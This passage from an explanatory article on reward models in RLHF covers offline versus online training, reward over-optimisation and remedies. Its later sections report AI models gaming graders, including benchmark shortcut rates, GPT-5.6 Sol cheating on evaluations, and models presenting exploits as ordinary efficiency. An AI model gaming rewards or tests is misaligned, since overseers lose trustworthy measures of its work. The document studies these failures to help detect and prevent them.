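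Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to implicit reward models' greater dependence on exact wording. An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole output, which tends to be similar for two sentences with the same meaning. An implicit reward is computed from the probabilities of the particular tokens in the output. If training makes "certainly" more likely at one point in an answer, it has to make the alternatives less likely, including synonyms such as "definitely".

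They showed this with statements that a model could agree or disagree with. The training data contained four ways of expressing agreement, labelled as preferred, and four of expressing disagreement. Both kinds of reward model ranked these perfectly. On paraphrases of the same answers, the explicit models were still 100% accurate, while the implicit ones were about 2% accurate. Guessing would give 50%, so training had pushed the implicit models' rewards for paraphrases in the wrong direction.

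More realistic tests used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained on general chat comparisons. Explicit reward models usually ranked paraphrased and translated answers better than implicit ones did, but the implicit ones did about as well or better when the subject changed from chat to mathematics or code. So explicit reward models generalise better mainly to new wordings of familiar content. Online RL on the original prompts probably produces many such outputs, which would help explain why an explicit reward model is useful there. A developer who plans to run RL on a new subject has less reason to expect this benefit.

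### Do the samples have to be fresh?

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tested sampling more directly. They used IPO, a relative of DPO whose loss aims for a fixed gap between the two outputs instead of widening it indefinitely. Their online method sampled from the current policy at every step. An 11-billion-parameter model supplied the "true" preferences, and they used its labels to train both the offline policy and a preference model that guided the online policy. The policies and the preference model each had 770 million parameters.

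On all four tasks (summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat), the online policies had higher win rates at the same KL divergence and a higher peak win rate. The offline results covered a range of learning rates, penalties and training lengths, while the online method used a single setting, so poor tuning of the offline method is unlikely to explain the gap.

The researchers then saved every pair that the online run had generated, with the preference model's labels, and trained an offline policy on them in random order, so that it saw the same outputs and labels as the online policy. It did little better than the ordinary offline policy on three of the four tasks and came close to the online result only on general chat. Shuffling the pairs hurt performance only when it was heavy.

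This experiment adds a condition to Fan and colleagues' argument. The shuffled dataset contained all the preference model's judgements of new outputs, so the offline policy had access to everything the preference model could generalise to, but it couldn't use most of that information. A pair from late in the online run compares two outputs that the starting policy would almost never produce, and changing the ratio of their probabilities hardly affects what it does produce. Online training used such a pair only after the policy had begun to produce similar outputs.

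In a related test, Tang and colleagues trained a model offline on pairs written entirely by the finished online policy and labelled with the true preferences. Despite the high quality of these outputs, the model improved only slightly on its starting point. SFT on the same outputs would raise their probability directly and make the model imitate the better policy, whereas a pairwise loss can be satisfied while both outputs become less likely. In these runs, even the preferred outputs in the original dataset lost probability, most clearly under offline training. The shuffled-data result may therefore understate how useful stored samples would be for scored-data SFT. But the researchers also tried a loss closer to SFT, and larger policies, and the online advantage generally remained.

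The one reliable way they found to improve the offline method was to use pairs from a model close to the starting policy. Swamy and colleagues' narrower dataset had the same effect. According to *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), several groups also found that DPO worked much better when they collected new pairs from the updated model each round, and one group found that this could even beat fully online DPO if they updated the reference model more often. So samples need to be fairly fresh, though not necessarily from the latest policy, which agrees with the results on refreshing a dataset for SFT.

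### Checking a reward model before an online run

Before starting online RL, a developer needs to know whether the reward model will stay accurate on outputs that the policy doesn't produce yet. Accuracy on held-out pairs from the original dataset doesn't measure this. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the preference model ranked the online policy's outputs less accurately as training went on, because those outputs grew less similar to the pairs it was trained on.

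The most direct check of whether the reward model still generalises is to have people compare pairs of outputs from the current policy and count how often the reward model agrees with them. With 200 pairs and an accuracy near 75%, the margin of error is about 6 points, which is small enough to detect a serious drop. Before training, the current policy is the reference model, so the developer also needs a short trial run to see how accuracy changes. Labelling 200 pairs from each of three or four saved versions of the policy shows how quickly accuracy falls as the KL divergence from the reference model grows. The developer can then add these labels to the reward model's training data.

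Best-of-N sampling with fresh human labels needs no training and shows whether outputs keep improving as selection by the reward model becomes stricter. The developer draws 64 outputs for each of a few hundred prompts and finds the one the reward model scores highest among the first 4, the first 16 and all 64. People then compare these outputs without seeing the scores. (A quarter of the time, the best of the 64 is already among the first 16, so there is nothing to compare.) If people prefer the best of 16 to the best of 4 but not the best of 64 to the best of 16, the scores have stopped being informative at that level. The reward model can't replace the human judges, because its highest score can't fall as N increases, whether or not the outputs improve.

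RL can move a model much further from the reference model than best-of-N sampling can in practice. When no two outputs have the same score, the KL divergence of best-of-N from the reference model is log N − (N − 1)/N, or 3.2 nats for N = 64. Reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000 samples per prompt. A reward model that passes a best-of-N test at N = 64 therefore still needs checking during a longer RL run.

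**Accuracy among the top-scored outputs.** Online RL moves the policy towards high scores, so errors among high-scored outputs do the most damage. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of these errors, because most pairs contain an obviously worse output. If quality and scores both follow normal distributions with a correlation of 0.8, the reward model ranks about 80% of all pairs correctly, but only about 61% of pairs within the top 1% of scores. The errors are no larger at the top, but the outputs there are closer in quality and so harder to rank. Some decline is therefore normal, but it becomes a concern when accuracy among the top outputs nears 50%, or when people often prefer a randomly chosen output to a top-scored one.

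Razin and colleagues' paraphrase test suggests a check that needs few new labels. Another language model rewords both outputs in a labelled pair without changing their content, and the developer sees whether the reward model still prefers the same one. A person should read a sample of the rewordings, since a careless paraphrase can change which output is better.

Public benchmarks are convenient for choosing which reward models to check, but they test fixed pairs of responses that the developer's policy didn't write. There is some evidence that such tests can predict usefulness, since in Swamy and colleagues' experiments, the types of reward model that predicted held-out comparisons best were also the best at selecting summaries at high N. That comparison covered only three types of reward model on one task, and it didn't measure the result of an RL run. Benchmark accuracy also doesn't measure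 reward variance, which affects how quickly RL can learn from the scores.

The choice of benchmark can even reverse the ranking of implicit and explicit reward models. When Razin and colleagues trained both kinds on chat data, the implicit models often matched or beat the explicit ones on mathematics and code, including problems from the widely used RewardBench benchmark, but did worse on reworded chat answers. A developer who wanted to improve a chat model but relied on the mathematics and code scores could have picked the reward model that performs worse on the outputs RL would produce.

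## When the reward model is wrong outside its training data

Checks before training cover only outputs that the policy already produces or can reach in a short trial run. Training then moves the policy beyond those outputs, and a reward model that passed every check can still be badly wrong about the new ones.

### How optimisation finds the errors

Write an output's score as its true quality plus an error, U = V + X. The error does its damage in four steps:

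1. In any batch, the outputs with the highest scores are more likely than the rest to be overrated, because an output can score highly either by being good or by having a large positive error.
2. Training makes those outputs, and others like them, more common.
3. The reward model scores the new outputs. Some are unlike anything the labellers compared, so its errors on them tend to be larger.
4. The top scores in the new batch owe more to error than the top scores in the last one did, and training reinforces them in turn.

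One round of scored-data SFT ends after step 2, while online RL can go through all four steps at every update.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out what selection does if the errors are pure noise. If V and X are independent and normally distributed, and X averages zero, then

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = \mathbb{E}[V] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)}\,\big(u - \mathbb{E}[V]\big)$$

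If the correlation between score and quality is 0.8, 64% of any gain in score is real and the rest is luck. But quality still rises with the score, however strict the selection. Quality can fall only if this relationship fails for some outputs, and Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the failure to outputs outside the reward model's training distribution. In their example, if the longer answer was better in all the training comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy then keeps adding text after it has stopped helping. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

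### Measuring the rise and fall

Human judgements are too expensive to collect at every stage of many training runs, so Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They optimised a language model against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-N. Most of the RL runs had no KL penalty.

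The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, flattened and fell. To describe the curves, the researchers measured how far the policy had moved by the square root of the KL divergence:

$$d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

With the gold score set to zero at the start, two simple formulas fit the results. The constants a and b differ between the two methods, and the lower rows of the table follow from the formulas by calculus.

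| | Best-of-N | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score at distance d | d(a − b d) | d(a − b log d) |
| Distance at the peak | a/(2b) | exp(a/b − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | a²/(4b) | b · exp(a/b − 1) |
| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | 2 × the peak distance | 2.7 × the peak distance |

The RL formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the curve up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

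Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so the decline was gentler. More comparisons also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000, even the larger proxies hardly beat chance. Using four times as many comparisons worked much better than making four passes over the same ones, which did no better than a single pass. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL for a 6-billion-parameter policy as for one with 1.2 billion parameters, though the larger policy gained less because it started from a higher level.

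RL needed more KL than best-of-N both to improve and to over-optimise. Best-of-N stays near the initial policy, and its KL grows only with the logarithm of N. Each RL step changes the policy produced by the previous step, so without a KL penalty the KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, and some of that change is unrelated to the reward. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL is a poor measure for comparing how much different methods optimise. Their conclusion is also a reason for caution about Tang and colleagues' comparison of online and offline training at equal KL.

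Best-of-N and RL look much more alike when compared at equal proxy scores. RL starts with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores but reaches a higher peak gold score. With unlimited data, one round of SFT on best-of-N samples converges to the best-of-N distribution. So in this experiment, even with an imperfect reward model, RL would have beaten an ideal version of best-of-N SFT if stopped at the right moment.

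The gold model is still a stand-in for people. It may share errors with the proxies, which have the same architecture. The experiment also leaves out cases where labellers pick an answer that only looks like what they want.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the RL formula also fits DPO and related methods, which train without online sampling, when GPT-4's win rates replace the gold score. A fixed dataset therefore does not prevent over-optimisation. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025), the researchers ran RL with a fake reward that a model could exploit by using the word "absolutely". Models that reason before they answer found the exploit sooner, but both kinds ended up using it at close to the maximum rate.

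### Why a low average error is not enough

Suppose the reward model's average absolute error on the reference model's outputs is ε, after removing any constant offset for the prompt. Let C be the largest factor by which training multiplies the probability of any output. The average error on the trained policy's outputs is then at most Cε, which gives

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \text{gain in score} \;-\; (C+1)\,\varepsilon$$

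If the score rises by 1 point and the average error is 0.1, best-of-4 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5, because C is at most 4. For N ≥ 9, the bound no longer guarantees any gain. The bound describes the worst case, in which all the error is on the outputs that training favours, and real results will usually be better. But training selects for such outputs, so the worst case matters more here than it would if the errors were random.

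The size of C depends on the method:

| Method | Largest possible C |
|---|---|
| One round of filtering that accepts a share s of outputs | 1/s |
| One round of best-of-N | N |
| k rounds of best-of-N | N^k |
| RL optimum with KL penalty β | exp((highest score − lowest score)/β) |

The earlier example with three outputs, one of them overrated, shows that a held-out test can miss a serious error in a reward model. That reward model's average error is only 0.01, and it would correctly rank about 99% of pairs of different outputs from the reference model. But RL with β = 1 multiplied the probability of the overrated output by 874 and made the policy much worse than before training.

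A developer can therefore use ε to draw some conclusions about one mild round of SFT, but almost none about a long RL run.

### When a KL penalty does not help

Online RL usually uses a KL penalty to try to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty can fail completely. Whether it does depends on the tail of the score distribution, meaning how quickly extreme scores become rare.

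A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of a score above t eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−ct). Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reference model's scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the reference model is arbitrarily close to zero. They construct such policies by moving a tiny share of the probability to outputs with enormous scores. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³. Moving 1% of the probability to outputs that score above 1,000 raises the average by about 15 points and gives a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Moving one part in 100,000 to outputs that score above a million raises the average by about the same amount, but the KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats. If the extreme scores are errors, nearly every output is as good or bad as before, and the average score no longer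 indicates their quality.

With an exponential tail, where the chance of a score above t is e^(−t), raising the average score by the same 15 points requires a KL divergence of at least 12 nats. Extreme scores are so rare under this distribution that producing them often enough to raise the average this much incurs a large KL penalty.

Kwa and colleagues also show that the optimal policy's true quality can grow without limit as the KL penalty weakens, so that over-optimisation never occurs. This holds if the errors and the true quality are light-tailed and independent of each other, the quality has no upper limit, and the scores are continuous. However, they say real reward models seem to violate the independence condition.

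Researchers looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. One model scored random strings of tokens, and the other scored random strings and 16,000 texts from a chat model. The score distributions were mostly close to normal, with one ambiguous case. An automated search for strings with very high scores found nothing dangerous. A policy that produced the best string 1% of the time would diverge from the chat model by about 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 points. The search covered a tiny fraction of the possible strings, so it doesn't rule out heavy tails, but these models probably don't have the catastrophic version of the problem.

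If tails are usually light, the decline that Gao and colleagues measured must have another cause. Kwa and colleagues suggest that error and quality depend on each other, so the features a reward model overrates often make outputs worse. They also note that their low-KL policies exist only in principle, and that the policy RL finds depends on how training goes.

Results on KL penalties are mixed. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so a penalty only had the effect of stopping the run early, though they warn that this may be sensitive to the settings. The penalty was more useful for image generators trained with *Flow-GRPO*, where it preserved image quality at about the same reward. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports a less favourable trade-off for language models. During RL with a grader that had a loophole, the model exploited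 it in up to 49.8% of its answers. A stronger KL penalty suppressed the exploit but also removed most of the benefit of RL, leaving accuracy within 3 points of the initial model's. The paper's method instead penalises outputs that the initial model's default persona would rarely produce, and it suppressed the exploit while keeping the accuracy gains.

I think an ordinary KL penalty can't distinguish a useful new behaviour from an exploit if the reference model rarely produced either. The penalty helps when the damage is a general drift away from normal outputs, as with distorted images, but helps much less when the exploit requires only a small, specific change.

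### Is scored-data SFT safer?

One round of SFT on selected outputs limits how much damage a reward model error can do, as the table of C values shows, but it doesn't stop selection from favouring overrated samples. Getting a high reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring is called *reward hacking*, and *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) treats it as a known problem of best-of-N sampling. SFT would teach the model to reproduce the selected outputs, including any that exploit those flaws.

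Kwa and colleagues' mathematics also applies when a developer keeps only outputs that score above a threshold. If errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavy tail, much heavier than that of quality, the average quality of the accepted outputs falls back to that of the whole dataset as the threshold rises, because a very strict threshold selects almost entirely for large positive errors. If the errors are independent and light-tailed, raising the threshold keeps improving average quality as long as better outputs exist.

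Errors that depend on quality can make a strict filter backfire even with light tails. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model is exactly right about outputs more than one standard deviation from the mean. On the middling ones, it makes errors with a standard deviation of 2 that average out to zero. Working through the numbers gives:

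| Threshold | Share accepted | Average true quality of accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.74 |
| 2 | 14% | 0.57 |
| 3.5 | 3% | 0.31 |

As the threshold rises, middling outputs that the reward model happens to overrate crowd out the good ones. Kwa and colleagues give 0 as the eventual limit, but the correct limit is 1, because the best of the middling outputs need the least overrating to pass. There is still a loss at practical thresholds, and it occurs even when the policy is fixed. A developer who applies a stricter filter and sees the training set's average score rise could be making the training set worse.

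Repeating the fine-tuning removes the limit on how far the policy can move. In the ideal case, eight rounds of best-of-4 match a single best-of-65,536, which is slightly beyond the most extreme selection that Gao and colleagues tested. Steps 3 and 4 of the mechanism also return from the second round on. The only remaining safety advantage is that the developer can pause between rounds to inspect the policy.

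### Comparisons of trained models

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) is the closest thing to a direct comparison of reward hacking after SFT and after RL. Thaman tested 13 models from four companies as agents with access to tools. The tasks, such as cleaning data or making a program faster, took several steps. Each could be solved honestly or through shortcuts, and Thaman counted how often the models took a shortcut.

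Two of the models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, share an architecture and pre-training. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training focused on SFT, exploited a shortcut in 0.6% of cases (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%). DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with RL directly from the base model, exploited one in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). The gap appeared in all four families of tasks. On harder versions of the tasks, the rates rose to 3.9% for DeepSeek-V3 and 22.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

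Thaman calls this strong evidence of an association but not a clean ablation, since the two models differ in everything that happened after pre-training. The comparison has further limits for a developer with one reward model. DeepSeek-V3's SFT was not a controlled case of scored-data SFT on the same reward, and the benchmark measures whether a finished model cheats on new tasks, not how much it exploited its training reward. RL also doesn't always lead to such rates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, whose training included RL as one part of a broader process, took no shortcuts on the standard tasks and had shortcut rates of 1.8% and 1.2% on the harder ones.

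In June 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that because OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, its measured ability depended heavily on how it was scored. This finding does not show whether RL or SFT caused the cheating.

A better experiment would train copies of one model with SFT and with RL against the same flawed reward, stop both at several levels of that reward, and have people judge the outputs. None of these studies did this. Their evidence supports the claim that models with heavy RL training tend to hack the reward more, but it doesn't show how much of the difference would remain if the SFT model's reward had risen as much.

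### The argument for avoiding RL, and the replies

Some people think the risk of exploited rewards is a reason to avoid RL when training a model to behave well. RogerDearnaley (2025) argued in the LessWrong forum post *The Best Way to Align an LLM* that RL is inherently adversarial, because the learner looks for any way to get a good rating and the rater has to make sure that good behaviour is the only way. A flaw anywhere can ruin the result, since in online RL the learner influences which outputs get rated. Supervised training doesn't involve this search, so if 99% of the training examples are good and 1% are bad, he expects the trained model to behave well about 99% of the time on similar inputs. Automated tools that filter the examples only have to work on the data at hand.

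The post mainly defends "safety pretraining", in which a developer labels good and bad behaviour in the pre-training data and later asks the model for the good kind. The argument is weaker for scored-data SFT, because the developer uses the reward model to select the training examples. Suppose 1% of a model's outputs exploit a flaw in the reward model and all of them score in the top 10%. If the developer keeps only the top 10% of outputs, 10% of the training set will be exploits. If the fine-tuned model reproduces that mixture and the developer applies the same filter again, the second training set can consist entirely of exploits.

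In the comments on *The Best Way to Align an LLM*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes wrote that RL may be the only way to get some powerful capabilities. His example was an AI that invents a new kind of business and builds it into a large company without human help. No dataset contains the right behaviour, because nobody has tried it before. If he is right, a plan that rules out RL also rules out building AIs with those capabilities.

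RogerDearnaley's best answer was to replace RL with training on labelled examples. He proposed turning the rater into a classifier that labels outputs as good enough or not good enough, using it to label a large set of examples, training a model on the examples with their labels, and then asking that model for good-enough outputs. He expected this to work as well as RL and to be more predictable, because the training doesn't reward the model for going beyond the best examples it has seen. Byrnes objected that somebody first has to produce the examples, which is the hard part when the idea is new. RogerDearnaley suggested that records of human executives working with AI assistants could supply some, and that a capable model might generalise from easier tasks. He also granted that RL makes some things easier, and that a reward such as a proof checker might have no flaws to exploit.

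Byrnes proposed a newly invented chess variant as a problem that needs RL, but he accepted another commenter's point that one could simply edit the rules in an old chess program. His question about how else to get the mathematical ability that RL with verifiers gives is harder to answer, and the results on exact rewards support his position, at least for hard problems that a model rarely solves.

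Other commenters doubted that the two methods differ so sharply in safety. One argued that supervised training on answers people rate highly would probably teach a model to flatter them, much as RLHF can. Another pointed out that RL reinforces behaviour the model has already sampled, and that by default the model doesn't plan how to get more reward. Both points seem right to me. If labellers prefer flattering answers, their comparisons are flawed, and so is a dataset selected with them. But RL can also find flaws elsewhere in the reward model through ordinary sampling and reinforcement, even if the model isn't planning to exploit them.

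The claims are partly compatible. RogerDearnaley is right that it is easier to build a scorer for a fixed dataset than one that stays accurate as the policy changes, but developers often want outputs the dataset doesn't have, as Byrnes says. Refreshing the dataset partly addresses both points, but as the outputs become newer, scoring them becomes as hard as it is in online RL.

### Warning signs

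**The reward model's score keeps rising while new human ratings stop rising.** The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes this as the recurring pattern of RLHF runs, in which the training reward keeps climbing while other evaluations peak and then decline. If the score has risen by a point since the last saved version but people prefer the older version's answers about half the time, the training since then has probably not improved the answers.

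**Answers get longer or repeat stock phrases.** Reward models often rely on length. *AutoRule* (2025) cites earlier work in which PPO with length as the only reward did about as well as PPO with a learned reward model. Answers can also get longer for legitimate reasons, such as a harder problem needing more reasoning, or because of how GRPO averages its loss. To test how much length contributes to the new policy's advantage, people can compare old and new answers of similar length. If the advantage disappears, most of it came from length. The lecture also mentions confident-sounding answers that are no more helpful, and repeated rare tokens that happen to score well.

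**The model's style changes in ways nobody asked for.** *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* compares several stylistic features of models before and after RL. Reasoning models used fewer bullet lists than the others and didn't necessarily write more, but their use of engagement bait, text meant to keep the user talking, increased, which a developer who tracks only length would miss.

**The model's reasoning mentions the scoring.** In Thaman's tests, when models with visible reasoning exploited a shortcut, they gave an explicit rationale 72% of the time, usually presenting the shortcut as ordinary efficiency. Reading the reasoning therefore catches many exploits, but not all.

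### Remedies and the evidence for them

*Stopping early* is the easiest remedy. According to the RL formula, a policy that goes 50% past the best distance still has 89% of the maximum gain, and one that goes to twice the best distance still has 61%. For best-of-N, the corresponding figures are 75% and zero. A developer who saves the policy regularly and has people compare a few versions should therefore get close to the peak in RL without locating it exactly.

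*Relabelling* attacks the cause. The developer collects human comparisons of the current policy's outputs, retrains the reward model on them, and continues. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit with their formula. If a run covers distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by

$$b\, d \,\log k$$

At the old peak distance, four stages would give about 2.4 times the gain of a single stage. This projection assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first and that the stages' distances add up. It must fail for very large k, because the formula breaks down over short distances. Relabelling also leaves the constant a unchanged, so it doesn't remove the ordinary noise that slows progress from the start.

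*Ensembles* reduce that noise by averaging the scores of several reward models. Under the normal model at the beginning of this section, averaging four reward models with independent errors would raise the share of each gain that is real from 64% to 88%. But reward models trained on the same comparisons share many errors. If the labellers consistently preferred longer answers, all four models will reward length, and so will their average. An ensemble helps most when its members learned from different labellers or different data.

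Pessimistic scoring is meant to make a reward model's errors harmless by making them underestimates. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* fine-tunes the reward model against best-of-N sampling to lower the scores of outputs that sampling would otherwise exploit. On a summarisation dataset, best-of-N clearly performed better with the adjusted reward model than with the original. On film reviews, where the true reward was available, a policy trained with PPO on the adjusted reward model beat the baselines. The paper's guarantee covers only policies whose outputs the dataset already represents well, so it is less useful to a developer who wants new kinds of output.

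Penalising length directly has worked less well, and it leaves other exploits available. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that a length correction changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but did not prevent over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

If the reward comes from a program that runs the model's work, fixing the program can help more than changing the training method. Thaman protected the grading files, checked each step and tightened the format checks. Averaged across the models, exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of cases, while the success rate barely changed (from 83.2% to 82.8%). Thaman tested these changes only on models that had finished training, but removing the same loopholes before an RL run would leave fewer exploits for training to reinforce.

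Supervised fine-tuning can also repair a policy after RL. *IR$^3$* (2026) splits a learned reward into a part that reflects real quality and a part that reflects exploits, and proposes four ways to use the split. Three optimise a corrected reward, by dropping the exploit part, subtracting it, or keeping it below a fixed limit. The fourth samples several answers per prompt from the RL-trained policy, keeps those that score high on the quality part and low on the exploit part, and fine-tunes on them. This works only because a policy that hacks its reward rarely does so on every attempt, and it requires the split to be accurate on the policy's current outputs. A developer without such a split could have people pick the answers that don't exploit the reward.
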